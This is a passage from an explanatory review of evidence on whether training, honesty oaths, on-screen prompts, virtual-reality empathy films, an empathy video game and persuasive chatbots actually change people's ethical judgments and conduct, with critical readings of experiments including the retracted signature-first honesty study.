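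This much shorter lesson changed behavior more than the hour-long course did. But the managers in the control group received no email at all, and the others may simply have done what senior executives had asked. Good timing also did not clearly work by itself, since a second video, sent by the same executives with the same timing, discussed effective teams without mentioning diversity, and its effects were not significant. The researchers also hadn't planned to analyze foreign nationals, so that result needs replication.

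Compliance training offers a useful comparison because people have every reason to follow some of its lessons, such as how to avoid phishing emails, fake messages that trick people into giving criminals access to their accounts. Ho, Mirian and colleagues, in *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice*, tested such lessons on more than 19,500 employees of a Californian hospital system over eight months of 2023. The hospitals sent everyone simulated phishing emails. Employees who clicked on a link saw either a lesson or, in the control group, an ordinary error page. The lessons reduced the average failure rate by only 2%.

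The lesson came seconds after the mistake and addressed one specific act, so neither delay nor vagueness explains the small effect. More than half of the training sessions ended within ten seconds, and employees completed fewer than a quarter. Those who finished an interactive lesson were 19% less likely to click on a later fake, but people who finish lessons are probably more careful anyway.

Getting people to pay attention is difficult even when the lesson is a game. The website *Integrity Games* teaches academic integrity through games, and its designers added a short quiz with personalized advice to interest students in learning more. Their paper, *The quizzical failure of a nudge on academic integrity education* (2023), reports a randomized trial in which the quiz failed to do this. Dee and Jacob's students, by contrast, had to finish the tutorial before they could submit their essays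 online.

Employers often do less than this and just send employees a written policy. *Is Less More*, a 2025 article about an experiment with 1,235 employees of a technology company, notes there is little field evidence that such policies even teach employees the law. One of the anti-bribery policies in the experiment was 19 pages long and written in legal jargon.

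## Honesty pledges and other prompts on screen

An ethics course is meant to change people in a way that lasts until they face a temptation, whereas an on-screen prompt appears during the temptation. For example, a tax form might have an honesty pledge just above the box for income, or a social network might show a prompt to reconsider when a user is about to post an insult. The user doesn't have to learn anything and may be unchanged the next day. A prompt mainly helps with the first of the four processes in Rest's model, noticing that a moral issue has come up.

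Prompts cost little and are easy to test, because software can show them to randomly chosen people and record what everyone does next. But the best-known finding about them was based on fabricated data.

### Signing at the top of the form

In 2012 Lisa Shu, Nina Mazar, Francesca Gino, Dan Ariely and Max Bazerman reported that people lie less on a form if they sign a statement of honesty at the top rather than the bottom. They reasoned that signing first makes people think about ethics before they can cheat.

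Their paper contained three experiments. In the first, 101 students earned $1 for each math puzzle they said they had solved, then filled in a mock tax form. Of those who signed at the bottom, 79% overstated their score, compared with 37% of those who signed at the top, according to *Data Falsificada (Part 1)* (2023), a post by Uri Simonsohn, Joe Simmons and Leif Nelson on their research blog, Data Colada. The second experiment was similar, with 60 students. In the third, 13,488 customers of a car insurer reported their odometer readings. Drivers who report more miles can expect to pay more, so they have a reason to understate the figure. Customers who signed at the top reported driving about 2,400 more miles (10%) than the others.

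Governments around the world spent time and effort applying this result. Then three researchers, including Bazerman, tried to build on it and couldn't. *Signing at the beginning versus at the end does not decrease dishonesty* (Kristal, Whillans and colleagues, 2020) reports five experiments with 4,559 people, who rolled dice or unscrambled words and were rewarded according to what they said they had achieved. Signing first made no detectable difference in any of them. The three then joined Bazerman's 2012 co-authors to repeat the first of the original experiments with 1,235 people. The difference in reported scores was about one standard deviation in the original and 0.04 in the repeat.

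These experiments tested only where the signature goes. As Kristal and colleagues point out, the results don't show that a promise of honesty is useless.

They also posted the old insurance data, in which they had noticed a large difference between the groups before the experiment began. Cars in the group that signed at the bottom had an average odometer reading of 75,035 miles, compared with 59,693 in the other group. They suggested that the randomization had failed, because randomly assigning more than 13,000 customers should have made the two averages nearly equal.

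Anonymous researchers downloaded the file and found a worse problem, which they described with Data Colada in 2021. The miles driven were spread evenly from 0 to 50,000, with none above that, so driving 500 miles was as common as driving 20,000. People often round large numbers when they write them down, but round numbers were no more common than others in the new readings. Half of the customers also seemed to be copies of the other half, with up to 1,000 miles added to each earlier reading and the copied figures in a different font. Data Colada concluded that someone had certainly fabricated the data, but couldn't tell from the file who. The journal retracted the paper that year, after its authors had said they would withdraw it (Retraction Watch, *Highly criticized paper on dishonesty retracted*).

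In 2023 Simonsohn and colleagues presented evidence that someone had also tampered with the data from the first laboratory experiment, by moving participants between groups in the spreadsheet. According to their post, Gino was the only author who helped collect and analyze those data. Gino denies the allegations. Harvard revoked her tenure in 2025. In November 2026 a federal judge dismissed all eight claims in her lawsuit against the university (Chavez, 2026, *Federal Judge Dismisses Former HBS Professor Francesca Gino's Claims, Averting Trial*). She has asked the judge to reconsider one of the eight, and Harvard's counterclaim for defamation is still pending (Chavez and Devine Guzmán, 2026, *Former HBS Professor Francesca Gino Asks Court to Reconsider Ruling*).

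Tests on real taxpayers were no more encouraging than the laboratory replications. A British local authority moved the signature from the bottom of a form to the top and found no significant change. In Guatemala, officials added a signature prompt to the pop-up box that checks whether a user is human, but tax collection did not increase.

### Twenty-one oaths and a tax game

A promise to be honest might still change behavior even if the position of the signature doesn't matter. *Effectiveness of ex ante honesty oaths in reducing dishonesty depends on content* (Zickfeld, Ścigała and colleagues, 2025) tested this with a megastudy, a single large experiment that compares many treatments using the same kind of participants and the same outcome. Researchers in the field suggested 98 ideas, and the team narrowed these to 20 oaths and added a plain one for comparison. The 21,506 participants, recruited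 in Britain and the United States through a website that pays study participants, played a game in which they could cheat on a tax. About 950 of them took no oath.

In the preprint *I Solemnly Swear I'm Up To Good* (2024), players sorted numbers into odd and even in four rounds of up to 30 seconds each, and earned a penny for every second left over. They then typed in their income, and the researchers took 35% of whatever they reported and gave it to the Red Cross. Nobody was punished for lying. A player who earned £1.00 kept 65p if she reported all of it, 86p if she reported 40p, and the whole pound if she reported nothing. The researchers measured honesty by tax compliance, the share of actual income that a player reported, which would be 100%, 40% and 0% in these three cases.

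Average compliance was 82.3% without an oath and 86.2% across all 21 oaths, an increase of 3.9 percentage points. Ten of the oaths had a statistically significant effect after correction for multiple comparisons, raising compliance by an estimated 4.5 to 8.5 points. The table shows some of the best and worst oaths, using plain averages that differ slightly from the estimates.

| What the oath added to a plain promise of honesty | Tax compliance | Players who underreported |
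|---|---|---|
| No oath at all | 82.3% | 31.3% |
| Nothing (the plain oath) | 85.0% | 27.5% |
| Named the act: "when reporting my final income from the sorting task" | 89.7% | 18.5% |
| Misreporting is forbidden in this study | 89.4% | 21.5% |
| Dishonest reporting takes money from the Red Cross | 88.5% | 22.2% |
| Dishonest reporting is a fraudulent way to get money | 88.2% | 22.2% |
| "I am an honest person" | 84.7% | 27.8% |
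| A promise made to earn the trust of fellow citizens | 82.7% | 28.8% |

The oaths that worked best named the act or stated the rule. Appeals to character, honor, empathy and trust did little. This doesn't fit well with the theory behind many of these oaths, that people cheat only as far as they can while still thinking of themselves as honest. On that theory, a player who has just declared "I am an honest person" should find it harder to cheat. Zickfeld and colleagues suggest that appeals to reputation and trust may matter less when nobody is watching. A vague promise may also leave room for excuses. A player can tell herself that she has been honest "in this study" overall while underreporting her income by a few pence, but that is harder if she has promised to report that particular figure honestly.

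The evidence that wording matters is stronger than the evidence for any particular wording. The oaths differed from one another by more than chance would explain, but none of the 20 was significantly better than the plain oath after the same correction. The top result among the 21 oaths was also probably due in part to luck, and a standard adjustment for this reduced the best oath's effect from 8.5 points to 7.4. The expert collaborators' predictions had a correlation of only 0.07 with the results, and members of the public did no worse at ranking the oaths. One of the ten successful oaths came from ChatGPT.

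The experiment can't separate the effect of the promise from the effect of the information that came with it. Some participants may not have known that misreporting was forbidden until they read the oath, since underreporting in a game could seem like a legitimate move. If so, the oath worked much as the plagiarism tutorial did, by correcting a mistake about the rules. The researchers didn't include a group that read the same sentences without promising anything, which would have separated the two effects.

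Mazar and Ariely, who co-wrote the retracted 2012 paper, were among the collaborators. Their involvement is less worrying than it might be because only the lead author had access to the data before the results came out, and the data are now public.

Earlier research on oaths had reported larger effects. A meta-analysis of 124 results that Zickfeld and colleagues cite found an average effect of d = 0.27, which fell to as little as 0.14 after correction for publication bias. In the megastudy, the effect was 0.09 for all oaths together and 0.20 for the best one. *Commitment to honesty oaths decreases dishonesty*, an earlier set of experiments by some of the same researchers, found an effect of 0.13 overall, though the oath increased dishonesty in one experiment. Around 0.1 is therefore a reasonable estimate for a typical oath.

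### From the game to a tax return

A player with average earnings of 49p could save only 17p by cheating. A self-employed plumber who hides £10,000 of income taxed at 20% saves £2,000, and a sentence on a screen may do little to deter him. The game also sent the tax to a charity, which most people probably prefer to the tax office.

Unlike taxpayers, the players also knew that the researchers had their true earnings, because the software had counted them and showed a slider that stopped at the true figure. About half of the players guessed what the study was about. Both facts could have made the oaths look more effective than they would be on a real form. But three-quarters of the players were completely honest, so no oath could improve the average much, and an oath might do more where cheating is common.

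The most practical difference is that many tax forms already include a promise. In Britain, people who file their own returns must tick a box near the end to state that the information is honest, according to The Psychologist, the magazine of the British Psychological Society. A government that already does this can gain only what a better oath adds to an ordinary one. In the game, that was at most 5.2 points, and it wasn't statistically significant after correction. The magazine puts the cost of British tax evasion at £5 billion a year, so a 1% reduction would be worth £50 million. The game can't show whether new wording would achieve that.

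The field experiments that Zickfeld and colleagues review, on taxes, exams and insurance claims, had mixed or null results. Shaul Shalvi, an economist who wrote a commentary on the megastudy, told Scientific American (*Making a Pledge Can Encourage Honest Behavior*) that researchers should first find out which oaths are robust, then test them in trials on the people they are meant for, and only then consider changing tax forms. That order seems right, since many governments adopted the signature at the top of the form before anyone had repeated the experiment behind it.

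### Asking Twitter users to reconsider

Twitter (now X) tested a different kind of prompt on people who didn't know they were in a study. Katsaros, Yang and Fratamico (2022), in *Reconsidering Tweets*, describe a randomized experiment that ran for six weeks in early 2021. A program scanned English-language replies for threats, sexual harassment and personal attacks. When users in the treatment group clicked to send such a reply, a box showed the text again and asked whether they wanted to review it. They could send it unchanged, edit it or delete it. Users in the control group never saw the box. All 219,052 people in the experiment had written at least one reply that the program flagged.

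Users sent 69% of the replies unchanged after seeing the prompt, edited 22% and canceled 9%. According to MPR News' *Want to send a mean tweet?* (2021), Twitter said that in its earlier tests a similar share of people, 34%, revised their reply or decided not to send it. That figure overstates the prompt's effect. When Katsaros and colleagues compared 100 edited replies with the originals, only 37 had become less offensive. In 23 cases the user had changed nothing that mattered, and in 18 they had only disguised a swear word, for instance with asterisks. Three replies had become worse. So the prompt improved or stopped about 17% of the replies it interrupted, roughly half of the 31% that users edited or canceled.

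Over the six weeks, users in the treatment group sent an average of 5.80 offensive replies, compared with 6.20 in the control group, a drop of 6.4%. The total number of replies didn't fall, so the prompt didn't drive people out of conversations. People outside the experiment also answered the treatment group's flagged replies a little more politely; 2.9% of their answers were offensive, compared with 3.1% for the control group.

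This is good evidence about conduct because it consists of what people wrote to one another in ordinary life. Its main weakness is that the same program triggered the prompts and counted the offensive replies. A user who learned to write a swear word in a way the program didn't recognize would have seemed to become more polite. All three researchers worked for Twitter at the time, though they reported the results that make the prompt look less effective.

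Users in the treatment group also wrote fewer offensive replies later. Compared with the control group, 4.3% fewer users wrote a second flagged reply and 12.9% fewer wrote a fifth. These counts include replies that users then canceled, so the differences aren't just a result of people canceling when they saw the box.

By a rough calculation, about three-quarters of the drop in offensive replies seems to have come at the moment of the prompt, and the rest from users writing fewer such replies in the first place. The treatment group received about 1.94 prompts per person. If users canceled 9% of the prompted replies and made another 7% inoffensive, as outside raters' judgments imply, that accounts for 0.31 fewer offensive replies per person, out of a total drop of 0.40.

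### Average effects, and why they shrink

Oaths and Twitter's box are both nudges, and their effects look disappointingly small compared with those once reported in reviews of nudges. Mertens and colleagues (2022), in *The Effectiveness of Nudging*, pooled more than 200 studies on topics such as food, finance and the environment, and found an average effect of d = 0.43. That would raise the share of people who make the encouraged choice from 40% to about 61%.

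Few policies achieve that, and other researchers soon attributed the result to publication bias. In *No Evidence for Nudging After Adjusting for Publication Bias*, Maier and colleagues (2022) reanalyzed the same studies. Selective publication makes published results cluster just above the threshold for statistical significance, and researchers can use that pattern to estimate what is missing. The corrected average effect was 0.04, with a plausible range from 0 to 0.14. Effects varied considerably between studies, so some kinds of nudge may work well even if the average one does almost nothing.

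Corrections like this depend on assumptions about unpublished studies. DellaVigna and Linos (2022) avoided that problem in *RCTs to Scale* by obtaining the full records of two American nudge units, which test small changes to letters, forms and websites for governments. They could include all 126 randomized trials the units had run, covering 23 million people, whether or not the changes had worked.

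| Where the trials came from | Average increase in the desired behavior | Increase relative to the control group |
|---|---|---|
| Academic journals | 8.7 points | 33% |
| Two government nudge units | 1.4 points | 8% |

DellaVigna and Linos attribute about 70% of the gap to selective publication, which small samples made worse. Most of the rest came from differences in the nudges themselves. Academics can change how a choice works, including what happens to people who do nothing, while government teams can often only reword a letter.

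Dividing every result by six on this basis would be a mistake. The oath megastudy and the Twitter experiment were both very large, and the megastudy reported all 21 oaths, including the failures, so publication bias has little to do with their results. The oath effect could still shrink on a form with real consequences, since the megastudy tested it in a game played for pennies. Twitter ran its test on its own users in normal conditions, so its result already reflects real use. The 6.4% drop it found is close to the nudge units' average relative change of 8%.

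Effects this small can still justify a prompt that takes almost no money or effort to add, but they are weak evidence that people have become more ethical.

### Whether prompts build a habit

Prompts could have lasting value if people who repeatedly stop to think learn to do so without being asked. The later restraint on Twitter is the best sign of this. But the prompts stayed on for the whole six weeks, so users may only have wanted to avoid them, and some had probably learned which spellings the program missed. MPR News reports a larger drop in Twitter's earlier tests, with 11% fewer offensive replies after the first prompt, but the same limitation applies if users in those tests kept seeing prompts.

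Other results from the experiment suggest that the prompt's effect wore off. Users canceled 11% of their replies the first time they saw it and fewer each time after that, while they became more likely to send the reply unchanged. People who would go on to see five or more prompts canceled as often at the first one as people who would see only one, then grew less responsive, so the decline wasn't just because the most abusive users received the most prompts. Katsaros and colleagues mention a more hopeful explanation for part of the decline. Users may have begun to think before they clicked, in which case the replies that still triggered a prompt would mostly be ones they meant to send.

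The oaths may have begun to fade even sooner. Half of the players who took an oath did so before the sorting task, and half just before they reported their income. Compliance was 85.0% in the first group and 87.4% in the second, compared with 82.3% among players who took no oath. By these averages, an oath lost nearly half its benefit during a task that took little more than a minute. The group without an oath was small, so the true loss could be well above or below half. Zickfeld and colleagues thought the difference between the two oath groups was too small to matter much in practice, but they say it raises the question of how long oaths last. A pledge that people choose for themselves and repeat for weeks might last longer, but the French students who pledged to eat less meat for a month were also no longer eating less than the control group three months later.

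Prompts like these probably don't build much of a habit. People learn to notice moral problems by practicing, but if a box appears whenever the software detects an insult, users who rely on it will have had little practice at recognizing when to stop once it is removed. A fixed sentence also can't respond to the excuses people make, while a chatbot that advises people to be honest could at least try.

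An institution can often leave the prompt in place, and then whether people keep reading it matters more than whether they form a habit. Katsaros and colleagues recommend changing the wording and design from time to time. People who see an oath once a year on a tax return may keep paying attention to it for much longer than people who see the same box twice a day. To find out whether any habit remains without the prompts, researchers would have to turn them off for a random half of the users and keep measuring behavior, which Twitter's experiment didn't do.

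## Virtual reality and video games that teach empathy

People may know the right thing to do, and notice when to do it, but still not care enough to act. Lessons on rules and prompts on forms can do little about that, so some designers try to build empathy, the ability to share and understand other people's feelings. They use virtual-reality headsets or video games to put users in someone else's situation, hoping that a person who has felt a little of what a refugee feels will be more willing to help one.

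Chris Milk, who co-created the virtual-reality film *Clouds over Sidra*, called the technology "the ultimate empathy machine" in a 2015 TED talk. A headset blocks out the room and shows a scene that shifts as the wearer's head turns, which gives many people a sense of being there. Milk's film follows a 12-year-old Syrian refugee, and the United Nations reported that it helped raise twice the usual amount in donations. But as Nelson and colleagues (2020) note in *Virtual reality as a tool for environmental conservation and fundraising*, such claims didn't come from controlled experiments. News coverage of Syria could have increased donations that year without virtual reality.

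The idea has better support from older research in which psychologists asked people to imagine another person's life. *Building long-term empathy* (Herrera, Bailenson and colleagues, 2018) describes one such study, in which people who took the perspective of convicted murderers felt more empathy for them and had more favorable attitudes toward them a week or two later. A headset might work better than imagination because it takes less effort and fills in details that people would otherwise supply from stereotypes. It might also backfire. When another researcher simulated schizophrenia by playing intrusive sounds for 15 minutes, listeners' attitudes toward people with the illness got worse.

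### Becoming homeless for 15 minutes

Herrera and colleagues ran two experiments using a story about becoming homeless. The main character loses a job, sells most of their belongings, and is still evicted. They sleep in their car until the police impound it, then ride a bus all night for warmth. On the bus, one man comes too close and another may try to steal their backpack.

In the first experiment, the researchers randomly assigned 117 people, mostly young adults, either to read this story while imagining it was happening to them or to experience it in a virtual reality headset. The headset users could look around and make choices, and had to search the car for a toothbrush, but nothing they did changed the ending. Both versions took about 15 minutes. The researchers questioned participants immediately afterwards and emailed them further surveys two, four and eight weeks later.

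| Average rating | Same day | 2 weeks | 4 weeks | 8 weeks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empathy, headset (1–7) | 5.29 | 4.90 | 4.87 | 4.99 |
| Empathy, written story (1–7) | 4.80 | 4.57 | 4.53 | 4.43 |
| Attitudes to homeless people, headset (9-point scale) | 6.56 | 6.54 | 6.40 | 6.35 |
| Attitudes to homeless people, written story (9-point scale) | 6.39 | 5.98 | 6.00 | 6.07 |

The headset users reported more empathy and more distress at first. The averages don't support Herrera and colleagues' statement that these differences later disappeared. The gap in empathy was about half a point on the first day and slightly larger at eight weeks. Their test checked whether the gap changed over time, and finding no change doesn't mean that the gap had closed. The headset didn't make people feel detectably closer to homeless people, either on the first day or later.

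The researchers emphasize that the headset had a longer-lasting benefit for attitudes. The headset group and the readers had similar attitudes on the first day, and the readers' attitudes then worsened more. But the gap was largest at two weeks and had halved by eight weeks, to about 0.2 standard deviations. Nobody measured attitudes beforehand, so the experiment can't show whether either version improved them.

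The clearest difference was in behavior. On the first day, the researchers asked participants to sign a petition for more affordable housing, reminding them that the measure would raise their taxes, and left the room while they decided. Among the headset users, 82% signed, compared with 61% of the readers, even though the two groups had just rated their support for the measure equally. When asked to donate up to $10 of their payment to a homeless shelter, the groups gave similar amounts, an average of $6.02 among the headset users and $5.44 among the readers.

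The second experiment was larger and more varied, with 439 people aged 15 to 88. The researchers recruited more than half of them at places such as museums and senior centers and tested them in a tent. They also added two cheaper alternatives. Some participants played through the same scenes on an ordinary computer screen, and others read a packet of facts and statistics about local homelessness.

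| What participants received | Empathy (1–7) | Average donation out of $10 | Signed the petition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Packet of facts | 4.79 | $7.63 | 75% |
| Written story | 5.31 | $7.86 | 63% |
| Story on a computer screen | 5.21 | $8.20 | 66% |
| Story in a headset | 5.16 | $8.00 | 85% |

The headset again increased signing by about 20 percentage points over the written story, so the first result probably wasn't due to chance. This time, however, the headset users felt no more empathy than the readers. We can't learn much from the donations because about 70% of participants gave the full $10, which left little room for any version to increase giving. The second experiment had no follow-up and didn't repeat the attitude questions, so the evidence for lasting attitudes comes only from the first.

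### Why the headset users signed more often

These results don't fit the theory that headsets lead people to help by increasing their empathy. The people who read the packet of facts felt the least empathy but signed more often than those who read the story or played it on a screen. In both experiments, people's empathy ratings barely correlated with the size of their donations (0.06 and 0.04). Herrera and colleagues conclude that empathy is unlikely to explain why people in the headset and fact groups signed.

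An alternative explanation is that enjoying a new gadget may have made people more generous, since most people in the second experiment had never worn a headset. Herrera and colleagues suggest that novelty could also have distracted people from the story and lowered their empathy ratings. Nobody in the comparison groups wore a headset, so the experiments can't separate the effect of experiencing homelessness in virtual reality from the effect of using virtual reality. A comparison group could have used the same headset for an unrelated experience, such as touring a coral reef, to help separate the two.

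Demand effects are another possible explanation. After 15 minutes in the role of a homeless person, participants in every group could easily guess what the researchers hoped they would do with a petition about housing, but an elaborate device may make that hope more obvious or make people feel they ought to seem moved. Demand effects would probably have raised reported empathy too, though, and in the second experiment the headset raised only the rate of signing.

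Signing the petition was also an easy way to help, since it took a few seconds and the tax increase was a distant prospect. The same caution applies to later studies that used petitions to test chatbots. The petition in this study wasn't real, though participants learned that only afterwards. Everyone had the chance to sign within minutes of finishing the story, so the eight-week follow-up didn't measure whether the headset users were still more willing to help. The closest measure of later behavior was a letter to an elected official at two weeks. The headset users wrote "we" and "our" more often than the readers did, but their letters weren't longer.

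### What a headset adds to the same story

A headset and a leaflet differ in content as well as medium, since the wearer sees places and hears voices that the reader has to imagine. The computer version in the second experiment comes closest to a fair comparison because it had the same scenes and choices as the headset version. 85% of people signed after using the headset, compared with 66% after the computer version, while empathy was about the same in both groups.

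The figures from Herrera and colleagues don't support their further conclusion that interactive versions work better than a written story whether or not people wear a headset. The share of people who signed was only 3 points higher with the computer version than with the written story, which could easily be chance. The researchers averaged the computer and headset groups together, and the headset group accounted for nearly all of the combined groups' advantage over the written story.

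The headset's advantage over the packet of facts is less certain. In the headset group 85% signed, against 75% in the packet group, a difference that fell just short of statistical significance. The true difference could be close to zero or as large as 20 points. Every group received some intervention, so the packet itself may have raised signing, or three-quarters of these people may have been willing to sign anyway. A charity would need to know which before deciding whether to buy headsets.

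Other experiments have found even less difference between a headset and a screen. *Virtual Reality and Empathy Enhancement*, an article on the ethics of the technology, cites a study in which people who used a headset to watch a documentary about solitary confinement felt about as much empathy as people who watched it on a computer and could turn the view themselves. In another study, newspaper stories produced more empathy when people watched versions of them in a headset or as 360-degree video on a screen than when people read them, but the headset did not do substantially better than the screen.

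*Virtual Reality Improves Emotional but Not Cognitive Empathy* (Martingano, Herrera and Konrath, 2021) combined 43 studies with 5,644 participants. Virtual reality increased emotional empathy, which means having feelings in response to another person's experience, but not cognitive empathy, which means understanding what that person thinks and feels. It did no better than cheaper methods such as reading about people and imagining their lives, and simple cardboard headsets worked as well as more immersive equipment. Martingano and colleagues suggest that a vivid scene can arouse feelings automatically, whereas understanding someone takes effort, which people may not make when a headset shows them the scene. If so, the vividness that was supposed to make virtual reality better than imagination could be a weakness.

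The distinction matters for giving because donors rarely meet the people they help. *Virtual Reality Empathy Doesn't Have Staying Power*, a NonProfit Times article about the meta-analysis, describes cognitive empathy as the key to compassion for people we can't see, such as those on the other side of the world. But the finding is still disputed, because two other meta-analyses found that headsets improved cognitive empathy more.

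*Exploring the Impact of Immersive Media on Prosociality* (Canet and Marin-Garcia, 2025) combined studies from those earlier reviews with newer ones, for a total of 85. Immediately after a headset experience, each study measured participants' responses to groups that face exclusion or stigma. The effect was again larger for emotional empathy (g = 0.45) than for cognitive empathy (g = 0.20, not significant), but the difference between what people felt or intended and what they did is more important.

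| Outcome | Average effect (g) | Number of studies |
|---|---|---|
| Empathy | 0.48 | 57 |
| Intention to help | 0.47 | 21 |
| Attitudes | 0.38 | 45 |
| Helping or giving | 0.14 | 9 |

An effect of 0.14 would raise the share of people who give from 50% to about 57%. That would be useful to a charity, but it is less than a third of the effect on intentions, whereas in Webb and Sheeran's collection of experiments the effect on behavior was a little over half the effect on intentions. The comparison is rough because only nine studies measured helping, most often as donations, and the differences between outcomes in the table weren't statistically significant. Even so, a charity that judged a headset film by viewers' stated intentions would probably overestimate how much they would give.

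Effects also varied by topic, averaging 0.53 for racism, migration and refugees but only 0.09 for a group of topics that included homelessness and addiction, perhaps because people blame those who are homeless or addicted for their own troubles. Herrera's team, which studied homelessness, had therefore chosen a topic where effects tend to be small.

Canet and Marin-Garcia found a clearer advantage for headsets than Martingano and colleagues had. Compared with ordinary video on a screen, a headset increased the measured responses by 0.53. When people watching on a screen could also look around in every direction, the advantage fell to 0.28 and was no longer significant. Part of the headset's advantage may therefore come from letting people look around, which they can also do with a computer mouse. Cardboard viewers had no significant advantage over cheaper media. In the eight studies that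 compared immersive perspective-taking with traditional methods such as imagining or reading, the average advantage was 0.31, which wasn't significant either.

Two experiments with refugee films measured giving directly. In *The limited benefits of using virtual reality 360° videos to promote empathy*, Martingano, Konrath and colleagues (2023) tested a headset film about child refugees. In a 2021 conference abstract on the trial, Martingano reports that the film temporarily raised emotional empathy, but did no more for cognitive empathy than an audiobook and didn't increase real donations. The researchers had registered the trial in advance, which makes it harder to dismiss the null result as one chosen from many possible analyses.

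Gugenishvili and Nyström (2024), in *Virtual Reality and Charitable Giving*, showed 100 people at a Finnish university a documentary about children displaced by war, either in a headset or on a desktop screen. The headset group felt more empathy, by about half a point on a seven-point scale. Participants then decided how much of a voucher they would give to charity if they were one of five people drawn to win one, and the two groups' decisions didn't differ significantly. But an experiment of this size could reliably detect only an effect of about 0.56 standard deviations or larger. Detecting an effect of 0.14 would have required about 1,600 people, so the result is compatible with a modest increase in giving.

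### A game that trains players to read faces

A video game can give people much more practice than a single film or headset session. In *Neural correlates of video game empathy training in adolescents*, Kral, Stodola and colleagues (2018) tested *Crystals of Kaydor*, a tablet game they had designed to teach empathy. Players meet aliens with humanlike expressions, name the emotion on each face, and move a slider to show how strong it is. Later, players choose an expression in reply, and the alien smiles if the response is fitting. Players also complete quests, such as finding missing birthday presents or sharing a ball with a child whom others have left out.

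The researchers randomly assigned 74 adolescents aged 11 to 14 to play either this game or *Bastion*, a commercial game in a similar style but without empathy training, every day for two weeks. *Bastion* was an active control, so the excitement of a new game couldn't explain a difference between the groups. Before and after the two weeks, the adolescents watched videos of real people describing emotional events and rated how each speaker felt from moment to moment. Their scores measured how closely these ratings matched the speakers' own.

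These scores fell by 0.03 among adolescents who played the empathy game and rose by 0.03 among those who played *Bastion*, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The largest benefit compatible with the data is about 0.2 standard deviations, so the game may have helped a little, but a large improvement is unlikely. Changes in the adolescents' ratings of their own concern for others didn't differ between the two groups either.

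After two weeks, brain scans did show a stronger connection in the empathy game's players between two regions of a network that is more active when adolescents judge feelings accurately. But players whose connections in this network strengthened more didn't improve detectably more on the video task. The empathy game's players who improved more did show a larger increase in a different connection, one linked to controlling emotions, and this correlation was stronger than among the *Bastion* players. Kral and colleagues conclude that the game produced brain changes relevant to behavior. That is a generous reading, because the game's players didn't improve on average, and a correlation between brain changes and individual improvement doesn't show that the game caused the improvement.

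The most likely reason for the null result is that the game taught a narrower skill than the test required. Naming the emotion on a cartoon face is different from tracking the changing feelings in a stranger's story, and the players practiced for less than six hours. KiVa's computer games added no detectable benefit either, although they let pupils rehearse situations they might face at school. Kral and colleagues didn't measure whether their players became more helpful or kinder to classmates. They had been encouraged by an earlier study in which people behaved more helpfully after playing *Lemmings*, a commercial puzzle game about guiding small creatures to safety that contains no empathy training.

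## Chatbots that change moral judgments

A chatbot can answer one person's objections, while an oath or a headset film is much the same for everyone. That is a good reason to expect more from an AI moral mentor than from earlier technology, and recent experiments show that chatbots can change what people say is right. The experiments in this section measured moral judgments, voting intentions, or people's ratings of their own awareness, but not their behavior.

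Many moral dilemmas have no agreed answer, so a chatbot can change someone's judgment without improving it. This problem hardly came up in training on plagiarism or bullying, because the designers knew which behavior they wanted.

### Conversations about rules and consequences

Lyu, Kim and colleagues (2026) built two chatbots on GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, for *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality*. They programmed one to argue from deontology, a rule-based view that some acts are wrong even if they would do more good than harm. They programmed the other to argue from utilitarianism, which favors whatever produces the best overall outcome. Participants discussed 20 dilemmas with one of the chatbots and, after each discussion, judged whether the act in the dilemma was appropriate.

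In ten of the dilemmas, a harmful act would bring about a greater good, so moral rules forbid it but its consequences favor it. In the other ten, the act would do too little good to justify the harm, so both rules and consequences count against it. The researchers needed both kinds because one person may accept a harmful act for the greater good out of concern for the people it saves, and another because hurting someone doesn't bother them much.

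The process dissociation method separates these two possibilities. It assumes that a person judges by consequences with probability U, and so rejects harm only when it isn't worth it. When consequences don't decide the matter, the person rejects the harm anyway with probability D, because it breaks a rule. This gives two equations:

- Share of harms rejected when they aren't worth it = U + (1 − U) × D
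- Share of harms rejected when they serve a greater good = (1 − U) × D

U is the first share minus the second, and D is the second share divided by 1 − U. Suppose two people each reject five of the ten harms that serve a greater good. One also rejects all ten pointless harms, which gives U = 1.0 − 0.5 = 0.5 and D = 0.5 / 0.5 = 1.0. The other rejects only six of the pointless harms, which gives U = 0.1 and D = 0.56. A test that used only dilemmas where the harm serves a greater good would give them the same score, although the second person cares less about both rules and consequences.

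In the first experiment, 124 people judged the dilemmas alone, discussed them with a randomly chosen chatbot a week later, and judged them alone again two weeks after that. They averaged about two and a half exchanges with the chatbot per dilemma. The table shows their average scores, in units of roughly one standard deviation.

| Chatbot | Inclination measured | Before | Right after | Two weeks later |
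|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule-based | Toward rules | −0.23 | 0.60 | 0.37 |
| Rule-based | Toward consequences | −0.18 | −0.34 | −0.33 |
| Consequence-based | Toward rules | −0.25 | −0.30 | −0.15 |
| Consequence-based | Toward consequences | −0.24 | 0.60 | 0.44 |

Each chatbot strengthened the inclination it argued for by more than 0.8 and had no significant effect on the other. After two weeks, 72% of the shift toward rules and 81% of the shift toward consequences remained. These effects are large for a single session. The novelty of talking to a chatbot is unlikely to explain them, because both groups did so and moved in different directions.

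The shift toward rules and the shift toward consequences shrank by similar amounts (0.23 and 0.16), so the data don't support Lyu and colleagues' conclusion that the first faded while the second stayed stable. They based this conclusion only on the first decline being statistically significant and the second not.

They also conclude that people had internalized the arguments. That is possible, but participants judged the same 20 dilemmas all three times. After two weeks, they may still have remembered the judgments they made after discussing the dilemmas, and repeated them without having adopted the principles behind them. New dilemmas at the last session would have shown whether people could apply what they had heard.

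A second experiment, with 274 Americans, included new questions and a control group that judged the dilemmas without a chatbot. Compared with this group, people who had talked to the rule-based chatbot were more inclined to judge by rules (d = 0.77) and less inclined to judge by consequences (d = −0.75). Those who had talked to the consequence-based chatbot were more inclined to judge by consequences (d = 0.67). For the new questions, everyone then imagined that their local government was considering 11 policies, such as mandatory vaccination, legal euthanasia and the torture of terrorists, and rated how likely they would be to vote for each.

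Lyu and colleagues estimate that the rule-based chatbot lowered support for all 11 policies by strengthening people's inclination toward rules. The drops in voting intention ranged from about 0.2 to 0.5 points on a seven-point scale. The consequence-based chatbot had no detectable effect of this kind, perhaps because people who care about outcomes still disagree about what outcomes a policy would have.

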